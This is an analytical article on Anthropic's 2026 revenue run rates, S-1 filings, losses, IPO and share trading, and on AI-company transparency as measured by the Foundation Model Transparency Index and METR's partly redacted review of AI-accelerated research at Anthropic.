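Anthropic's suppliers are counting on its sales to keep growing. In the six months after the April announcement, the company took in nearly $30 billion, the amount the announced run rate implied for a full year. Growth slowed sharply in August and September but picked up again in October, the last month with a published run rate.

### A year's revenue in six months

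Anyone who used the $30 billion run rate to judge what Anthropic was worth or could afford was treating it as a forecast, although Anthropic didn't present it as one. Filed revenue was $11.555 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.956 billion in the third, for a total of $28.5 billion, or 95% of the annual figure in six months.

Counting from April 6 leaves out about $0.5 billion from the first days of April and adds October sales of roughly $0.2 billion a day. By that count, Anthropic's revenue since the announcement passed $30 billion around October 10.

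The April figure was therefore much too low as a forecast. Projecting the growth rate forward would have given a forecast that was too high and even further off. If the run rate had kept rising by 1.25% a day, it would have reached about $400 billion by the end of October, compared with the actual $81 billion.

### How much growth slowed

The table shows the growth between published run rates as a rate per 30 days, with the May figure dated May 28. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* attributes the July figure to an unnamed person cited by Reuters. The September figure is Ehsan's own calculation.

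| Date | Run rate | Growth per 30 days since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| April 6 | over $30 billion | 46% |
| Late May | $47 billion | 30% |
| July 31 | over $65 billion | 16% |
| September 30 | about $71 billion | 4% |
| October 31 | about $81 billion | 14% |

Growth in filed revenue also slowed, from 144% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third. The increase in dollars shrank too, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year. Comparisons with the previous year barely show the slowdown, because third-quarter revenue was still 12 times as high as a year earlier.

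The Next Web advised readers to treat the $65 billion as tentative until Anthropic published accounts. The method used earlier for the first quarter can now test that figure. The run rates in the table imply revenue of about $11.7 billion for the second quarter and $17.1 billion for the third, both within 2% of the filed amounts. If the July run rate had been only $60 billion, third-quarter revenue would have been about $16.5 billion, almost $500 million less than Anthropic filed. The test depends partly on Ehsan's September figure, but the source's number fits the filed revenue well.

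Some analysts spotted the slowdown before the S-1 was public. In mid-October, reporters learned that third-quarter revenue was about $16.8 billion. In the newsletter post *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, Blodget (2026) subtracted about $5.4 billion for July, which left $11.4 billion for August and September, or $5.7 billion a month. He concluded that Anthropic had "barely" grown since July. The company had also given investors no run rate for September, and he suspected this was because the number wasn't impressive enough.

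The financial blog ZeroHedge made a similar calculation, which 赵颖 (2026) reported in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, an article on a Chinese business site. ZeroHedge put monthly growth in August and September at 3.4% to 6.6%. On that trend the run rate would be about $89 billion at the end of the year, but many investors had expected more than $100 billion.

Both were right about the late summer, when the run rate rose only 9% in two months. But October was much stronger than ZeroHedge's trend. To get from $81 billion to $100 billion by the end of the year, the run rate must grow about 11% a month in November and December. At the late-summer pace, it would end the year near $88 billion. A Christmas dip could lower the year-end figure. Anthropic warned in its filing that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

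Blodget suggested that the slowdown could have come from a quiet August, too little computing capacity to meet demand, customers wanting less AI, or customers switching to cheaper Chinese models. October's rebound fits the first two explanations better, since customers who had switched would probably not have returned so soon. Anthropic was also renting expensive computing at short notice that quarter, which supports the capacity explanation. But one good month can't rule out weaker demand.

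Lower prices explain little of the slowdown. Nolan reports from the filing that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%, still far below 144%.

### From an operating profit to a loss

The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, taxes and changes in the value of financial instruments. The adjusted margin also leaves out stock-based pay and certain charitable charges. The first-quarter loss in the table is the half-year result, a loss of $693 million, minus the second-quarter profit.

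| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4,731 million | −$1,667 million | −13% |
| April to June | $11,555 million | $974 million | 19% |
| July to September | $16,956 million | −$567 million | 15% |

From the second quarter to the third, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and operating expenses by $6.9 billion. According to Rijo, Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on two costs. One was $5 billion for compute under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. The other was $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations.

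The $5 billion is the full price of the short-term compute. Only part of it was a premium for renting late, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much. If long-term capacity would have cost half as much, the premium was $2.5 billion, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion. Even a premium of 11% of the bill would account for the whole loss.

Excluding only the donation charges, operating profit would have been about $1.4 billion. Adjusted operating income, which also excludes stock-based pay, was $2.46 billion, slightly more than in the second quarter. This measure overstates profit, because paying staff in shares is a real cost to the other shareholders. But it is useful for comparing the two quarters, since it removes the donations and still counts the expensive compute. Adjusted profit held steady in total but fell per dollar of sales.

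Anthropic expects to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, which should improve the margin if sales keep growing. If they don't, the company can't easily get out of paying for the long-term capacity, whereas it could soon have stopped paying for the more expensive short-term compute.

### Why the net loss was $104 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was about $104 billion, three times its revenue. Operating losses made up only $1.26 billion of that. Most of the rest came from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

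Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that converts into shares worth $1 billion. Investors then value the company at five times as much, so the note is now worth $5 billion. If the company carries the note at its current value, the higher valuation means it has to record a debt of $5 billion and a loss of $4 billion, although it has paid out no money.

According to Ehsan, $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter was a non-cash charge of this kind. It covered convertible notes, derivatives and SAFEs (contracts that give an investor shares later in return for money now). The comparable charge for the first half was $72.4 billion, and the two charges together account for about 91% of the nine-month loss.

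The charges do reflect a cost to existing shareholders, whose stake shrinks when the notes become shares. But they are almost no help in judging whether customers pay enough to cover Anthropic's costs. The operating result and cash flow are much better guides.

### Outages and frustrated developers

Several warning signs appeared soon after the April announcement. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* described outages, tighter usage limits and complaints that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse. Its successor, Opus 4.7, scored better on benchmarks, but some users complained about bugs and higher token costs. OpenAI was trying to win over the frustrated developers.

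Revenue more than doubled in the quarter when the outages happened, so they were mainly a sign that Anthropic had more demand than computing capacity. They may still have been expensive, since part of the $5 billion that Anthropic spent on short-term compute in the third quarter presumably went toward relieving the shortage.

No public data show how many developers left. OpenAI's revenue grew about 49% in the third quarter, slightly faster than Anthropic's, after growing much more slowly in the spring. That is consistent with some developers switching, but new customers could have produced the same result.

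Users were also angry when Anthropic removed Claude Code from the $20-a-month Pro plan for some of them, in what it called a limited test. The direct risk to revenue was small, since losing a million Pro subscribers would have cut the run rate by $240 million, less than 1% of $30 billion. The greater risk was that developers who use Claude at home would stop recommending it at work.

### Customers' alarm at their bills

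The complaints about cost were more serious because they came from the businesses that supply most of Anthropic's revenue. In June, Axios cited a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Bain summed up the result as "the value didn't arrive". The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential".

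The later figures show no general decline. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September. Rijo reports that net revenue retention was about 900%, far above PitchBook's June estimate. This means that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much.

However, retention over a full year can hide a recent cut. A customer that increased its spending tenfold by June and then cut it by a tenth would still show ninefold growth. The late-summer slowdown is therefore better evidence about the worries from June, and it is consistent with some customers setting limits.

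The Bain survey is weak evidence about Anthropic. It asked about cost savings from AI in general, but a company may buy Claude to produce more software with the same staff. Disappointed customers can also keep spending until they set next year's budget, so any resulting cuts may not show up until early 2027.

Pressure on prices is easier to see in the accounts, which include $600 million of price cuts and discounts. 赵颖 also cites an index showing that Anthropic's token prices had fallen to a record low by October, and Ramp data showing that businesses were using more AI while their spending on it was flat at best. Anthropic's revenue rose 14% on an annualized basis that month, so either its customers' usage must have grown faster than prices fell, or Anthropic was doing better than the AI companies in Ramp's data as a whole.

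Despite these figures, many customers could still leave if a cheaper model became good enough, because they have no long-term contract. Michael Levine, the finance chief of Fireblocks, told Axios that nobody could make a three- or five-year bet on AI because any competitor might jump ahead. Anthropic's compute contracts commit it for longer than that.

### The share sale at $83

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company sold about 980 million shares at $83 a day later, valuing it at roughly $1.5 trillion. Seven strategic partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock at the same price. The total raised later reached $119.5 billion, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as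 its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026).

At that price, buyers were paying about 18 times the October run rate, or 42 times revenue for the twelve months to September. They evidently believed the revenue was real, since they had access to Anthropic's accounts and ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer. But they relied on the same filed figures that readers can check, so the price adds no independent evidence that Anthropic had reached $30 billion in April.

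The price mainly reflects what investors expect Anthropic to earn. Suppose the company eventually keeps 25 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, and investors then value it at 25 times its yearly profit. To be worth $1.5 trillion, it would need $240 billion in annual revenue, about three times the October run rate. Paying $83 made sense only for a buyer who expected revenue to reach roughly that level, and the 2026 accounts can't confirm that it will.

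The price also doesn't show how much the slowdown worried investors. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) reports that over the summer they had expected a valuation of $2 trillion. By the time of the sale, the Nasdaq 100 index of large, mostly technology companies had fallen 13% from its October peak, so some of the drop in Anthropic's expected value probably came from the wider market. The $26 billion from partners is also a weak guide to investors' concern, because companies that sell chips and computing to Anthropic have reasons to invest beyond the return on the shares.

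Trading since then shows how loosely the share price is tied to revenue. The shares closed at just over $97 on November 19, their first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Five days later they were below $83 (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). *Anthropic (NASDAQ: ANT) Stock's 49% Rebound* (Scott, 2026) gives a low of $73.85 and a price of around $110 on December 1. On December 4 the shares reached a record $124.17, then dropped to $114.44 the same morning (每日经济新闻, 2026, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*).

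Anthropic published no new quarterly results during those two weeks. Part of the latest rise in its share price may be unrelated to its sales. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports that the company will join the index on December 21, and funds that track the index will then have to buy the shares whatever the price.

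## Weighing the Axios warning about AI transparency

On April 29, 2026, about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, VandeHei and Allen (2026) listed "six facts" from the previous 60 days in *Axios AM*, under the headline "We've been warned". They wrote that Anthropic's revenue had risen sharply, that AI was writing its own code and that companies now disclosed the least about their most capable models. Together, these claims suggest that AI companies become more secretive as they earn more and their products become more powerful.

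The filed accounts support the claim about revenue, but the claim about disclosure is only half right. The leading companies publish very little about how they build their models, but they aren't the most secretive overall, and there is no good evidence that rising revenue made them publish less.

### Where the claim came from

The claim about disclosure very probably comes from Stanford HAI's yearly survey of AI, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which states that AI companies "grew less transparent this year". It cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025. The Social Science Research Council summarized the survey in nearly the same words as the column, calling the most capable models "among the least transparent", which is a weaker claim than calling them the least transparent.

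The scores are also older than 60 days. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced them on December 9, 2025, nearly five months before the column. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. At the steady growth estimated earlier, Anthropic's run rate was then about $3 billion. It was still below $7 billion in September, when companies finished responding to their draft scores. The index therefore can't show how Anthropic behaved after its run rate reached $30 billion.

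### How the index scores a company

Wan and colleagues ask 100 questions about each company and give one point for each satisfactory answer. The questions fall into three groups:

- **Upstream (34 points):** the data, computing power, money and other resources that went into the model.
- **Model (30 points):** its design, abilities and risks, and how the company released it.
- **Downstream (36 points):** who uses it, what the company allows and how it monitors misuse.

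A company earns a point, for example, if it publishes the amount of computing used in the model's final training run. Two researchers score every answer separately. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 scores in 2025 and settled the others by discussion. Companies can then correct or add to their answers, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. A higher score can therefore partly reflect the work a company put into its replies.

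All points count equally, although some disclosures matter far more than others. Every company earned a point for publishing its terms of use, but none earned the point for disclosing how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to measure the model's abilities. A large overlap could make a model look better than it is, because it would have trained on many of the test questions.

### How far disclosure fell

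The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates the change in companies' behavior because the 2025 edition had different questions and covered different companies. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Some of the revised questions were stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by saying only that its model could generate text, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

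Four of the 13 companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) were not in the 2024 edition. They averaged only 21.5 points. The table shows eight of the nine companies that were in both editions. The ninth, AI21 Labs, also scored slightly lower in 2025.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
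| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average | 52.9 | 47.1 | −5.8 |

These companies' average fell by about six points, a third of the drop in the published average. The rest of the drop came mainly from the change in which companies were included. But without IBM and Writer, the average fell much more, from 50.5 to 35.

The new questions may account for some of that decline too, so the best evidence comes from the nine questions that stayed the same. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta gave the number and type of chips it used to train its earlier model, but only the type for its newer one. According to the blog Virtual Uncle's summary of Stanford's survey, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have also stopped publishing the size of their training datasets and how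 long training took. Disclosure fell, but by less than the published averages suggest.

### Whether the leading companies disclosed the least

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged 40.7 points in 2025, the same as the average for all 13 companies. (One passage in the study lists Anthropic's score as 43 instead of 46, but only 46 fits the published average.) xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 points each.

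The column's claim is much closer to the truth for information on how companies build their models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI earned more than three of the 34 upstream points. Wan and colleagues also found that companies were most secretive about the models that, by outside estimates, took the most computing to train. The next table shows the share of available points Anthropic and OpenAI earned on selected topics.

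| Topic | Anthropic | OpenAI | Average of 13 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 25% | 8% | 31% |
| Size and content of the data | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Computing and its environmental impact | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Risks and their evaluation | 60% | 60% | 32% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 80% | 80% | 37% |
| Rules for acceptable use | 100% | 60% | 69% |

A single score doesn't show that both companies were far more open than average about risks and safeguards, and far less open about data and computing.

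There is also no clear sign that disclosure fell most at the companies earning the most from AI. The largest declines were at Mistral, a much smaller French company, and Meta, which let others download its flagship model. OpenAI earned more than Anthropic in 2025 and lost more points, but two companies are too few to show a pattern.

Anthropic's history does not fit this pattern well. Its transparency score rose from 36 in 2023 to 46 in 2025, while its revenue grew from $41 million to $4.6 billion. OpenAI's score fell from 48 to 35 over the same period.

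Anthropic's five-point drop after 2024 may not reflect a decision to publish less. It prepared its own report for the 2024 edition but left the researchers to compile one in 2025, although its staff later answered their questions. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the other six, among which Anthropic scored highest. Writing a report lets a company release information that researchers couldn't have found, though companies that decline to write one may also be more secretive.

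### Whether revenue was the cause

Higher revenue could make a company more secretive. Suppose that learning one of Anthropic's training methods would let a rival take 1% of Anthropic's sales for a year. That would cost Anthropic $30 million at a run rate of $3 billion and $300 million at $30 billion. Anthropic would have ten times as much reason to keep the method secret, even if its views on openness hadn't changed.

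Wan and colleagues offer some support for this explanation by linking the cases in which companies stopped disclosing information to AI's change from a research field into a commercial market. But a company can face commercial pressure to keep secrets before it earns much, because secrets are also valuable when it only hopes for large sales.

Selling to businesses can push companies to be more transparent. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell AI mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, while the seven that also have a consumer app averaged 30. The gap is widest for upstream questions, according to the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses building products on a model want to know about its training data and risks because they take on some of those risks themselves.

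Anthropic is in the group with consumer apps but gets most of its revenue from businesses, and it has the highest score in that group, which fits the explanation. Still, Anthropic's customers kept spending more while it earned only three of the 34 upstream points, so few of them can have required upstream information before buying.

Other causes could have had the same effect. Copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to hide where their training data came from, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. Competition and security concerns also give them reasons for secrecy. The index can't separate these causes, and it has only three editions, between which the questions and companies changed. A better test would be to ask the same companies the same questions before and after a large rise in revenue.

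### What the share sale changed

"Transparency" can refer to a company's finances, how it builds its models, or how safe those models are. Anthropic's share sale made the company much more open about its finances but had far less effect on the other two.

| Subject | What Anthropic had published by April 2026 | What the public learned by November |
|---|---|---|
| Finances | Selected run rates and customer counts | Audited yearly accounts, quarterly results, large contracts and dependence on major customers |
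| How it builds models | Very little about data or computing | Total computing costs and the names of major suppliers |
| Safety | Policies, test results and risk reports | More risk warnings, another risk report and METR's partly redacted findings |

The new financial information does include some details about how Anthropic builds its models. In the 2025 index, Anthropic earned no points for computing, not even the one for naming a provider, which nine of the 13 companies earned. Its S-1 describes contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, so Anthropic would probably earn that point now.

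Total computing costs don't reveal what a particular model cost. Anthropic's total for training and research combines many models with experiments that may never lead to a product. IBM, by contrast, told Wan and colleagues that one of its Granite models cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final run of the main training stage.

The S-1 contains unusually strong safety warnings for investors. Fried writes that Anthropic wanted every investor to know that its product poses existential risks to humanity. Kahn (2026), in *The big takeaways and big questions from Anthropic's S-1*, found the company's finances strong but also saw large risks to its business and "perhaps, all of us". Investors can use such warnings to decide whether to buy shares, but judging how likely the dangers are takes test results and other technical evidence.

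### The evidence missing from METR's assessment

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, had much better access to Anthropic than the public has. It spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 investigating whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR studied internal data on training compute, staffing, and both released and unreleased models. It also read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees.

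METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the tests are analyzed. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Most tasks outside the tests are less clearly defined, and it is uncertain whether the finding applies to them. AP (2026) left out that limit when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

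METR also tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, though it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. This partly supports the column's claim that AI was writing its own code, but help from AI includes more than writing code.

The public can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material was confidential and could help other AI developers move faster.

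The agreement protected METR's independence in some ways. METR could share its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and identify any finding that depended heavily on missing evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't judge for themselves whether the evidence fits a speed-up closer to 1.1 or to 2.9. That matters because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and left both its researchers and Anthropic's very uncertain.

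The $30 billion run rate was much easier to check, since Anthropic later filed its quarterly revenue.

A sentence in Anthropic's August risk report also shows how much careful wording can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the one METR received. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

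The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's models was low as of July 15, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

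In May, METR (2026) raised a more basic objection, that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. A company can earn points on the transparency index for publishing a risk evaluation, but the points don't show whether the evaluation is convincing.

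The November redactions may reflect the sensitivity of what Anthropic shared with METR rather than growing secrecy as the company expanded. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had removed only five passages from the public version of another report that METR reviewed, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Its run rate then rose several-fold before the November assessment, but METR also saw much more sensitive material in that later project, including data on unreleased models. If Anthropic had refused to share it, there would have been less to redact and the public would have learned less.

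### The case for withholding information

Companies that explain their secrecy mostly cite competition. For 27 of the index's 100 questions, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary and withheld to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons. It said details about training data could help someone poison the data by planting harmful material where the company will collect it. It also argued that rivals could combine the amount of computing with other details to work out its methods, and that attackers might use the same information to find weaknesses.

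Anthropic's reason for the METR redactions is stronger than its standard answer to the index. If faster AI development is dangerous, publishing methods that speed it up would add to the danger. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow down, and the redactions are consistent with that. They also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more, because both would lead the company to remove the same passages.

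Critics have two good replies. Brinsa argues that the public received METR's verdict without the evidence behind it. This is a problem when the evidence is ambiguous, since another expert might have reached a different verdict. Wan and colleagues point out that some companies disclose far more than others, with IBM earning all 34 upstream points, and conclude that companies have a choice about how much to disclose. Even Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, publish enough about how they prevent theft of their models to earn the point for that topic.

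IBM's example shows that a company can publish this information, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could do so with as little harm to its business. A rival would probably gain little from the recipe for a $10 million model, but much more from the recipe for one of the world's most capable models. The case for secrecy is weaker for facts that would hardly help a competitor. For example, Anthropic publishes none of the main figures on the environmental impact of training its models, yet learning how much water Anthropic used probably wouldn't help a rival improve its own model.

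As a compromise, outside evaluators could review the most sensitive material privately, much as auditors check accounts without publishing every invoice. But auditors apply established accounting rules, while experts still disagree about how to measure whether AI is speeding up research. Giving several evaluators the same access would give the public more reason to trust a conclusion whose evidence it can't see.

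### What the law requires companies to publish

The law requires AI companies to disclose much more about their finances than about their models. As a listed company, Anthropic has to publish regular financial results and audited yearly accounts. OpenAI won't have the same duties until it registers shares with the SEC.

The European Union's AI Act applies to both companies because they offer their models there. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, with penalties due to start a year later. Companies must publish a summary of their training data, which should improve disclosure in one of the areas where Anthropic and OpenAI scored worst. Wan and colleagues note that the act requires little other public disclosure from these companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a code of practice on how to comply. It encourages them to consider publishing more of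 their documentation but doesn't require them to.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks but lets them redact trade secrets. A company can therefore meet that requirement and still withhold the kind of technical details that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.
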